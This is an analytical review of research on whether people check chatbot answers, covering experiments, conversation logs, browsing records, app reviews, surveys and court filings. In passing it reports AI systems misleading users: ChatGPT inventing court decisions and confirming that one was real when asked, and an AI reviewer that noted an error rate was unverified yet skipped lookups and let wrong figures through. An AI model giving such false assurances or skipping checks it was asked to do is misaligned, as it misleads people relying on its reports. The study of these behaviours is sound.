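Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether free access to the web protects people from a chatbot's errors. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or use any other website or AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

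Most people opened non-AI websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63), while 54 did so for some. They were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. A warm, emoji-filled style made people agree more with wrong answers but had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

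Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the person. This is compatible with the evidence that stakes matter, because all six questions were trivia with the same reward. Treating every answer the same way also makes sense for someone who can't tell which ones are wrong. Never checking would even have made financial sense. Participants earned 10p for each right answer, so a perfect check would have gained them 5p on average, equal to about 14 seconds of pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour.

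Yazan and colleagues found that opening more non-AI pages did not predict whether people got the answer right. They suspect that many people stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. But web searches were also unusually unhelpful in this study, because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. The study's correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher. The result shows that searching is a weak check when the web contains the same mistake, but not that it fails for questions with a clear official answer, such as the refund rule.

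People who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found. People who felt familiar with the topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because the misleading answer was the one they had heard before.

Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, used a more realistic share of errors. Fifteen people on a US university campus judged 30 true-or-false GPT-3.5 answers about Alzheimer's disease, 28 of them right and two deliberately wrong. They first saw the answers alone, then again beside ten Google results they could open.

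| | Answers alone | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 28 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Time per answer | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

The search results helped people recognise right answers, but they also seem to have made wrong ones more convincing. After seeing the results, participants accepted 77% of right answers, up from 70%, and 74% of wrong ones, up from 50%. The rise for wrong answers narrowly missed statistical significance and rests on two statements, so it may not hold for other errors. Part of the change may have come from seeing every answer a second time. People who opened more links were better at avoiding wrong answers, which suggests that skimming the results led people to accept them, although more careful people may simply open more links.

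All this took about 22 extra minutes per person. Participants accepted about two more right answers on average, but they did not catch more of the errors.

### Seeing a citation without opening it

Many people take cited sources as a sign that an answer is accurate. In the CNTI interviews, people typically looked over the list of sites or hovered over the links, then judged the answer by the names they saw. Most assumed that the text matched the sources. One American felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

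That reasoning works better for a newspaper or an encyclopedia, where thousands of people read the same article and someone else may already have found and reported a mistake. A chatbot writes its answer for one reader, so if that reader doesn't open the links, probably nobody will.

A user who sees a citation but doesn't open it has not checked the answer against anything. The citation shows at most that the chatbot named a source, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that even this source may not exist. A recognisable site name is slightly better evidence, but a reliable site can have several pages on a subject, and the chatbot may have misread the one it used. Twelve of the 30 people in the Technion study judged Bing Chat by whether its sources were suitable, and relied on names they knew rather than examining the sources. This led some to distrust it, because it cited news sites when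 they wanted scientific ones.

A list of links can also make an answer seem better supported than it is. Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw long replies that cited at most five sources in the text but listed many more, 33 in one case. Two participants became suspicious and looked through the full list, while a third did not.

Citations can be useful even to people who don't open them. In the experiment with the fictional Theta, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers even though most participants never clicked them. The benefit of opening a citation depends on reading the relevant passage, including any conditions attached to it. The traveller, for example, would look for the name of their own fare on the page rather than for a sentence that matches the answer.

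### Asking the same chatbot again

People often respond to an answer they doubt by questioning the same chatbot. Interviewees told CNTI that they asked for corrections or instructed the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" sources. This instruction may change which sources the chatbot cites, but the user still cannot confirm that the new answer matches them without reading them.

Asking again in the same conversation is a poor way to check an answer because an LLM continues from everything already in the chat, including its own mistakes. Starting a new chat removes that influence, but the model is still the same. If the new answer conflicts with the old one, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look further. If the two match, both may still be wrong because the model may make the same mistake consistently.

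The same chatbot can give both right and wrong answers to a question, as Yazan and colleagues found when preparing their experiment. They asked GPT-4.1 each question repeatedly until they had one of each. Their participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than usual, but when the researchers looked only at wrong answers, sending more messages made no detectable difference.

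Dabran-Zivan and colleagues recommend asking a chatbot what evidence supports its claims, how expert its sources are and whether scientists agree. None of their participants asked about expertise or consensus, although the introductory session had covered this approach. The study did not test whether such questions would have exposed errors. The questions could help if the reply leads to something the user can look up, but a model may also produce a fluent defence of its mistake.

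### Asking another AI

Comparing two chatbots seems to have been the most common check among the people CNTI interviewed. It helps less when the chatbots make the same mistakes, because their wrong answers then agree.

| Errors that the two share | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, as expected by chance | 81 | 1 | 18 | 1.2% |
| Half | 85 | 5 | 10 | 5.6% |
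| All | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% |

If the chatbots' errors are unrelated, their agreement reduces the chance of error from 10% to about 1%. If they share half their errors, agreement reduces it only to 5.6%, still above the 4.5% threshold for checking the company brief. Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because unrelated mistakes are then unlikely to match.

Different chatbots can make the same mistakes because they are trained on overlapping text, and those that search the web may use the same misleading page. Yazan and colleagues found that AI search summaries had trouble with the same conflicting sources as chatbots. In the film experiments, models from three companies all failed on the hardest question.

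Disagreement between chatbots is a useful warning, but a non-expert may be unable to tell which one is right. Choosing the more detailed or confident answer would mean relying again on the weak cues that made the check necessary.

Yazan and colleagues nevertheless suggest using other AI tools as a check, because participants who opened more AI pages were more accurate overall. But their further analysis found that participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted AI more than they usually did, so the people who used several AIs may just have been better at the task. Opening more AI pages predicted higher accuracy when the first chatbot was right, but had no detectable association with accuracy when it was wrong, which is when a check is most needed. The experiment may also have favoured this method. The researchers had repeated their questions to get a wrong answer from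 the chatbot, so a second AI may have been more likely to disagree with that answer than with a mistake chatbots usually make.

Chatbots performed poorly as fact-checkers in a direct test. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* evaluated 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Each model's score, called macro F1, averages how accurately it used each rating. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score at most about 0.17.

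Without web access, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Versions with more advanced reasoning gained only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's models often failed to find useful pages. When models received summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for the same setup without them.

The low scores exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to know whether a claim is broadly true, because choosing a neighbouring rating counts as a mistake. The high score is inflated because the models were reading work by the organisation whose ratings they had to predict. The large gap still suggests that access to the right evidence mattered much more than reasoning. Companies have kept improving their models and search tools, so the scores may soon be out of date.

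Lijo's experiment shows that an AI may not look at the right evidence even when it has access to it. In one part, an AI reviewed briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer always looked something up, and no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but still looked nothing up.

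The wording of the request could therefore matter. If a traveller asks a second chatbot whether the refund answer "looks right", it may give an opinion without searching. Asking it to find the operator's conditions for an advance ticket at least gives the traveller a page to compare with the answer.

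## What studies of real use record

Most of the people described so far knew that researchers were watching them, or answered questions that researchers had chosen. Field studies examine what people do with AI for their own purposes, usually through the incomplete records they leave. If a traveller asks a chatbot about a refund and then cancels a booking, the chat log contains only the question and the answer. A browsing record shows the visit to the operator's website but not what the traveller thought of the page. An app review exists only if the traveller was annoyed enough to write one, and a survey months later depends on what they remember.

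### Conversation logs

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of careful use in 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January. Anthropic lists 24 behaviours that it considers part of using AI well. The study covered only the 11 that can show up in the chat itself, such as clarifying a goal, checking facts, pointing out missing context or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

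An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified each of the eleven behaviours as present or absent in each conversation. A user who checked one claim out of twenty therefore counts the same as a user who checked all twenty. The results hardly varied by day of the week or across six languages. This makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show the classification was accurate, because a classifier that missed a certain kind of check would miss it every day and in every language.

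In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more instructions but questioned the result less.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
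| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

The difference in fact-checking amounts to about 37 fewer conversations in every thousand with a check that the classifier could detect. Anthropic offers three possible explanations. People may see no need to question a polished result because it looks finished. The tasks may also differ, since factual precision matters less in designing a screen layout than in writing a legal analysis. Or people may test the result outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

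The last explanation is very plausible for programs. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people nearly always evaluated the agent's code in some way beyond the compulsory checks, and much of that testing would not appear in a chat log. The explanation is less convincing for reports and letters, which people can't test by running them. The published differences combine all kinds of artifact, so they don't show whether people check documents less than they check ordinary answers.

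Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. It advises people to "stay in the conversation" partly for this reason. But questioning a reply requires sending another message, which makes the conversation more likely to count as building on earlier replies. Longer conversations also give people more chances to show any of the behaviours. The figure is therefore weak evidence that continuing a conversation makes people more critical.

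The sample left out everyone who asked one question, read the answer and closed the window, which may be how people most often use a chatbot for a quick fact. In WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, most conversations have only one user message. Its users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

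Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, made the most direct attempt so far to count errors that users don't comment on, using 100,000 of these conversations. Three AI models first tagged each turn with signals, such as a frustrated user or a chatbot admitting a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had given any sign of a problem. It classified 62,557 conversations as failures. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these and a clear sign in 12%. The remaining 9% were mixed.

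A "failure" here can be a true answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask, or a story in the wrong style, so the 79% is not the share of wrong answers that people accept. The most common type, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", is an abrupt end to the conversation, but people also leave abruptly when they have what they need.

Silence is also hard to interpret. In 63% of the 100,000 conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to object. If one traveller believes a wrong refund rule and cancels, while another doubts it and checks the operator's website, their logs are identical if neither writes back. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures showed no sign of a problem, which suggests that the overall figure depends heavily on how many users had a chance to object.

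An AI model judged whether each conversation had failed, without comparing it with a known correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations when both worked from the same tags, but on 86% when they worked from the full transcripts. Agreement between models shows only that the classification is consistent.

The chats came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The share of failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this result was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new answers and couldn't react to them.

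Wrong answers are also hard to count in real conversations because people receive facts they did not ask for. *WildClaims* (2025) gives examples from the same collection in which people wanted help with editing a profile, legal writing and a piece of fiction. The replies contained claims about a tool's capabilities, the contents of a law and life in feudal Japan. A study that counted only factual questions would miss these claims, but counting every claim would include many that the user had no interest in, such as a historical detail in a story.

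### Browsing records

Browsing records can show some of the checking that chat logs miss. The best-known example is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used browsing data from March 2025 for 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches that month, and 18% of these produced an AI summary above the results.

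When a search results page included an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They opened a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages with only ordinary results.

The tracking software did not record clicks directly. In April, the researchers repeated every search and saved the results, including up to three sources from each summary. If the next page a person had visited in March matched one of those sources, they counted that visit as a click on the summary. This method misses clicks on a fourth source and on sources that had disappeared by April. The 1% figure could therefore be somewhat too low, but the missed clicks are unlikely to hide a widespread habit of opening sources. The measure of "ending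 a session" is also loose, because it included leaving the browser for as little as five seconds.

The page layout may discourage people from opening the sources. On a phone, according to the same researchers, the summary may not show any sources until the user presses "Show more". The 1% is a share of visits, not of people, so someone who ignores the sources for a film's release date might open them for a question about a tax penalty.

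Pages with and without a summary also came from different kinds of searches, which weakens the comparison between them. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to visit its website, while someone who asks a question may be satisfied with a sentence. People might have clicked less on the pages with summaries even if Google had not shown the summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used a statistical model on the same data to adjust for the length and form of each search and for each person's general habits. The differences remained, but the researchers do not claim that the summaries caused them.

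In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

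| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that led to no outside page, where Google offered a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Searches that led to no outside page, where Google offered none | 50% | 47% |
| Outside clicks per search, summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Outside clicks per search, summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The extension changed nothing on pages where Google offered no summary, and the two groups behaved much the same there. Where Google offered one, hiding it led people to an outside page in 18 more of every 100 searches. The difference came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. Summaries appeared in about 42% of searches, far more often than in the earlier data.

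In an August 2026 article with slightly updated figures, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks. People who opened an outside page stayed there about as long whether or not they had seen summaries, so there is no sign that the remaining clicks were unusually careful checks. People with summaries didn't rate their searches as better or easier than people without them did.

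These results show that summaries replace some of the reading people would otherwise have done, but not that people ended up with more false beliefs. Many of the lost visits would have been to the first search result, which may have been no more accurate than the summary. People may click an outside link to buy something rather than to check the summary, and they can compare a summary with the snippets below it without clicking. Neither project tested whether the summaries were right, so the results can't show whether people clicked more often when a summary was wrong.

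People follow links to outside websites less often from ChatGPT than from Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed desktop browsing by US households between October 2024 and July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to an outside website through a ChatGPT link.

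That comparison makes ChatGPT's users look more trusting than the data can show. Many sessions, such as those where someone wants help with an email, involve no web search and may offer no links. The researchers could not see what people had typed, so they could not separate these sessions from those with factual questions. They also counted a visit only if the browser recorded that it came from ChatGPT. If a traveller checked an answer directly with the operator by typing its address into a new tab, the researchers would have counted the session as having no visit.

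### App reviews

People who catch an AI in a mistake sometimes complain about it in public. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, in *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), collected about 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, written between 2022 and 2024. They narrowed these down in several steps:

- A search for words such as "chatbot" and "answer" left about 350,000 reviews.
- A search for phrases such as "made up" and "wrong info" left about 20,000.
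- A program scored those reviews by how likely they were to describe false output, and the researchers selected 1,000.
- Two researchers read the 1,000 and confirmed that 350 described what the study calls hallucinations.

Of the 350 confirmed reports, 38% described wrong facts, 25% nonsense or irrelevant output, and 15% invented information. The rest included contradictions, endless repetition, sudden changes of tone and malformed images. The study therefore counts much more than wrong answers to questions as hallucinations. Only 75 reports came from general chatbots, while 120 came from apps that generate content such as pictures.

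Massenon and colleagues state that about 1.75% of the 20,000 reviews flagged as relevant to AI errors describe hallucinations. However, they read only 1,000 of those reviews and found hallucinations described in 350, or 35%. They divided 350 by the full 20,000, so 1.75% is a minimum, since the 19,000 unread reviews presumably contain more reports. If the 1,000 were typical, the full set would contain about 7,000 reports. It is unclear how typical they were, because the paper describes them both as a random sample within each type of app and as the 1,000 highest-scoring reviews.

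The reviews that reported false output gave an average of 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI. The researchers take this as evidence of how much such errors annoy people. But their program gave higher scores to reviews with one or two stars or strongly negative wording, so the method favoured angry reviews. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Promises of Developing Generative AI Apps*, had an LLM sort the topics in 676,066 reviews of 173 apps instead of starting from words for errors. They found that people mostly rated the AI features highly, although ratings for content quality declined over time.

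Complaints include only errors that somebody noticed, so they undercount errors and overrepresent the obvious ones. One example in the study's list of error types is a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England, which almost any reader would catch. A traveller given a plausible but wrong answer about refunds on an advance ticket would not discover the mistake until the operator refused the refund, and might then blame the operator or not remember where the information came from.

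Users can also report an error when the chatbot was right. The researchers confirmed that a review described false output, but they did not confirm that the output was false. A user who wrongly believes that a cheap ticket is refundable might give one star to a chatbot that correctly said it wasn't.

### Surveys

Researchers can use surveys to ask about what happens away from the screen. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out the cause of symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In Pew's February survey, a quarter or fewer said they used chatbots for medical advice. Use may have grown between the two surveys,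 but a list of specific reasons also helps people remember uses they wouldn't think of as "medical advice".

Nearly all of these users found the information helpful (47% extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful), but their ratings don't show whether it was accurate. Someone with a worrying symptom may find it very helpful to read that the symptom is harmless, even if that is wrong, and will go on believing it unless the symptom gets worse.

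Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked more directly about checking health information and acting on it. In May 2024, they surveyed 297 people from several countries, recruited through a website that pays research participants. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

| Source of health information | Users | Cross-checked it | Followed the advice |
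|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Of 63 people, 12 said they had cross-checked a chatbot's information and 30 said they had followed its advice, so at least 18 followed advice without reporting a check. It is unclear how much of that advice was wrong or how much harm it could have done, since a third of these people had asked about diet and a third about fitness.

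Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as cautious because fewer of them followed the advice. The low rate of checking suggests the opposite, and with only 63 people, neither figure is precise. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 11% to 30% for the share who checked. The questions also covered a whole year, and people probably use search engines far more often than chatbots for health questions, which gives search users more chances to check at least once.

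*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) cites a US survey in which 160 people, 31% of those who had used ChatGPT for health information, said they had changed their medication because of it. Some may have talked to a doctor first, and some of the changes may have been right, but the survey shows that a substantial number of people act on chatbot answers when the stakes are high.

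F-Secure ran a larger survey on checking in April, covering 1,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom (*AI chatbots*, 2026). The company sells security software, so it has an interest in people feeling unsafe. Among those who used chatbots, 89.5% said checking the answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility. Yet 29.9% said they checked regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never.

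F-Secure treats this as a gap between what people believe and what they do, but someone can accept responsibility for checking and still decide that a recipe or a film recommendation isn't worth the trouble. The company also claims that people make no more effort to check sensitive answers than trivial ones, but it doesn't break down the figures by type of question. People in the CNTI interviews described making more effort to check sensitive answers, at least for legal questions.

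The most common reason people gave for not checking an AI answer was that they had no reliable source to check it against (37.5%), followed by the answer already seeming good enough (34.4%). Fewer said that checking took too long (19.2%) or that they didn't know how (15.4%). If people reported their reasons accurately, telling them to check more would do little for the largest group, who would first need a reliable source. In a separate question, 47.3% agreed that they didn't question a response further if it sounded right.

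A quarter of users (25.2%) said they had followed AI advice on a major life decision, and 30.9% said they had relied on an answer without checking it. The second figure is oddly low, because more people than that said they rarely or never check, and another third said they check only sometimes. Nearly all of these people should have relied on an unchecked answer at some point. Respondents may have taken "relied" to mean something more serious than believing an everyday answer. Whatever the reason, the apparent rate of unchecked reliance can range from under a third to well over two-thirds depending on how the question is worded.

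Surveys miss undiscovered errors too, because someone who acted on a wrong answer without finding out will describe it as a right one.

### Court filings

Court records give unusually clear examples of people accepting a false answer and acting on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it answered yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

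Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of cases from around the world in which courts have dealt with material invented by AI. Many involve non-expert users who represent themselves. Each case has a ground truth, because the cited decision either exists or doesn't. Each also provides clear evidence of reliance, because somebody signed the document and sent it to a court.

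However, the number of cases is not enough to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because few people disclose that they used AI to prepare a filing. It is also not enough to calculate how often people let an invented citation through, because a lawyer who looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it leaves no trace in the court's files.

The count also depends on detection, because a case is recorded only if a judge or an opponent searches for the citation and the court then mentions the problem. As courts become more alert, they will find a larger share of the invented citations, so the database could grow even if lawyers became more careful. Errors that are easy to prove are also more likely to be recorded. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a decision doesn't exist, but when the AI misdescribes a real decision, the error may only lead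 to an ordinary argument about what the decision means.

### The missing share

None of these records supplies the figure that would best describe how well people cope with AI errors in ordinary life:

share of wrong answers accepted = wrong answers that users accept ÷ all wrong answers that users receive

To calculate it, a researcher needs to know two things about the same answer: whether it was wrong, and whether the user accepted it.

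| Record | Was the answer wrong? | Did the user accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Only if somebody checks it later | Only if the user says so in the chat |
| Browsing records | Usually unknown | Unknown, though some checks are visible |
| App reviews | The user believes so | No, or not any longer |
| Surveys | Usually unknown | Only in general terms and from memory |
| Court filings | Yes | Yes, but only in cases that came to light |

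Combining these records doesn't show how often people accept wrong AI answers. Suppose 1,000 people read a wrong AI summary and 990 of them open none of its sources, as the 1% figure would suggest. The share who accept the summary could be 95% if most of the 990 believe it, or 20% if most of them notice that it contradicts the search results below it or never cared about the answer, and the browsing record would be the same. Multiplying a chatbot's error rate by the share of people who say they rarely check wouldn't give the rate either, because people may check more or less often on the questions where errors are common.

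A study could in principle measure the missing share directly by taking a random sample of real questions and answers, having specialists identify the wrong answers, and asking each user what they had believed and done. Sampling would be the easiest part, because companies that run chatbots already hold the conversations.

It is hard to record whether an answer was wrong and whether the user noticed. Specialists would have to judge answers that depend on details the user never mentioned, such as the type of ticket they had. The people who agree to take part may be more careful than those who refuse. Asking users about an answer right away may make them suspicious of it, but if researchers wait too long, users will have forgotten it. A researcher who found a dangerous medical error would also have to warn the user, and could then not learn whether the user would have noticed it alone.

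## How laboratory tasks differ from everyday use

No record of real use shows what share of wrong answers people accept, so it is tempting to borrow the figure from an experiment. Writers who do this seldom spell out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. In the puzzle experiments, people followed 73% of the wrong answers that a chatbot gave them.
2. Everyday use resembles the puzzle experiments.
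3. So people follow about 73% of the wrong answers they get in everyday life.

The first step is a measurement, but the conclusion also depends on the second, which assumes that everyday use resembles the experiment in whatever affects whether people accept AI answers. At least eight differences could matter, some by raising acceptance and others by lowering it.

### The question and the person asking it

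In most experiments, the researchers choose the questions, and they often choose ones that people get wrong. Jones and colleagues, for example, did so deliberately. People know little that would help them reject a wrong answer to such questions, so they probably accept wrong answers more often in these experiments than they do across everything they ask a chatbot.

People who ask their own question also have information that laboratory participants lack. The traveller has a booking confirmation, and somebody with a rash can look at it again when the answer mentions blisters. But they also hope for particular answers. A traveller who wants the money back may be glad to read that the ticket is refundable and look no further. Choosing one's own question could therefore make people more or less likely to notice errors, and so far there are only arguments about which. Visani Scozzi and colleagues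 watched people work on tasks they had already planned, but did not compare them with people working on assigned tasks.

The evidence about prior knowledge is better. In the first conversation of two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the assistant discussed questions that students had answered with great confidence. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, being right gave it no such advantage. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so everyday questions probably resemble the ones students were least sure of. If so, an experiment on familiar material would understate how often people accept a chatbot's answers, though how much people know about their own questions is a guess.

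### How often the AI is wrong

In many experiments, about half of the AI's answers are wrong, probably a far higher share than in everyday use. Suppose Helen, who flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, reads 1,000 answers.

| | 500 of 1,000 wrong | 30 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 200 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 300 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 97 |
| Share of her doubts that are justified | 80% | 11% |
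| Share of the answers she accepts that are wrong | 40% | 2% |

Helen misses 60% of the errors in both columns, but the share of her doubts that are justified differs. When 30 answers are wrong, only about one doubt in nine is justified, and the others waste her time or make her reject something true.

Helen is a made-up example, but her figures are realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments.

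A person whose doubts are nearly always unjustified has good reason to doubt less. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that keeps the total cost lowest:

best criterion = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (A ÷ M)] ÷ sensitivity

Here p is the share of answers that are wrong, A is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed error. If the two harms are equal and half the answers are wrong, the best criterion is 0, at which Helen would catch 70% of the errors. If only 3% are wrong, the best criterion rises to about 3.4, and she should object to almost nothing. At that error rate, it returns to 0 only when a missed error is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. This can easily happen, for example when a five-minute check protects a £60 ticket.

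### Missing what is rare

People become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call the resulting increase in misses the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

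In laboratory tasks, what people are looking for usually appears in 50% of cases, far more often than many professionals encounter it. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Older research on vigilance, the watchfulness needed to monitor a machine, suggested that people are more likely to miss signals when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as hard to reduce.

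*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower. If Helen kept her sensitivity of 1.03 but became so trusting that she flagged only 2% of right answers, she would catch about 15% of wrong ones, or about five of the 30 errors instead of twelve.

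Whether this happens with AI answers may depend on feedback. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces without immediate feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people begin to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. Chatbot users judge answers one at a time and seldom learn whether they judged correctly, so their situation is more like these sorting tasks than like search tasks with feedback.

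People who expect targets to be rare can miss many of them, even when they get no feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The researchers announced the share of cancerous cells before each block of images but gave no feedback after the practice blocks. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because they all leaned towards answering "healthy". Chatbot users may likewise expect errors to be rare because of a product's reputation.

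Inattention could add to the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and linked most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. People who have read many correct AI answers may similarly begin to skim.

All of this evidence comes from studies that used images. No published experiment seems to have had people read AI-written answers while varying only the share of wrong ones, say between 50% and 3%. Lijo varied the error rate in AI-written drafts, but the reviewer was another AI.

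The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closest, because some students saw no errors before the last conversation and others saw only errors. The students who had seen no errors accepted the final wrong answer far more often, but only when students received feedback. This fits the results from visual search, although four conversations are few and an assistant that is always wrong is unlike a real chatbot.

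Experiments in which half the answers are wrong therefore probably understate the share of errors that people accept in everyday life, but they greatly overstate the number accepted. Even the more trusting Helen would miss only about 25 errors when 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, compared with 300 when 500 are wrong.

### Warnings, stakes and other sources

Experiments tend to draw participants' attention to accuracy. Jones and colleagues, for example, told participants, "Think critically about the information that they provide." Even asking people whether an answer is right suggests that it may be wrong. A warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues helped people detect false answers, which is direct evidence that laboratory tasks understate how readily people accept answers in everyday use. The difference may be small for chatbots that display their own warning, unless people have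 stopped noticing it.

Experiments without rewards probably overstate how often people accept wrong answers to important questions. Participants rarely stand to lose more than pennies, while people asking about a tax penalty or a lump have more reason to be careful. In the puzzle experiments, payment and feedback together doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. The evidence covers only small sums, because researchers can't ethically put somebody's savings or health at risk. For trivial questions, experiments may understate acceptance, since paid participants have agreed to pay attention, unlike someone settling an argument over dinner.

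Many experiments also do not let participants consult other sources. In one task from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people imagined being stranded in a desert or on the Moon and ranked 15 items by their value for survival, without outside information. In another, they summarised an article with an AI's help but could not use a search engine. The restriction makes sense for the survival task, which is an exercise in common sense, but in everyday use, a traveller who gets a wrong refund rule from an AI can check the operator's website.

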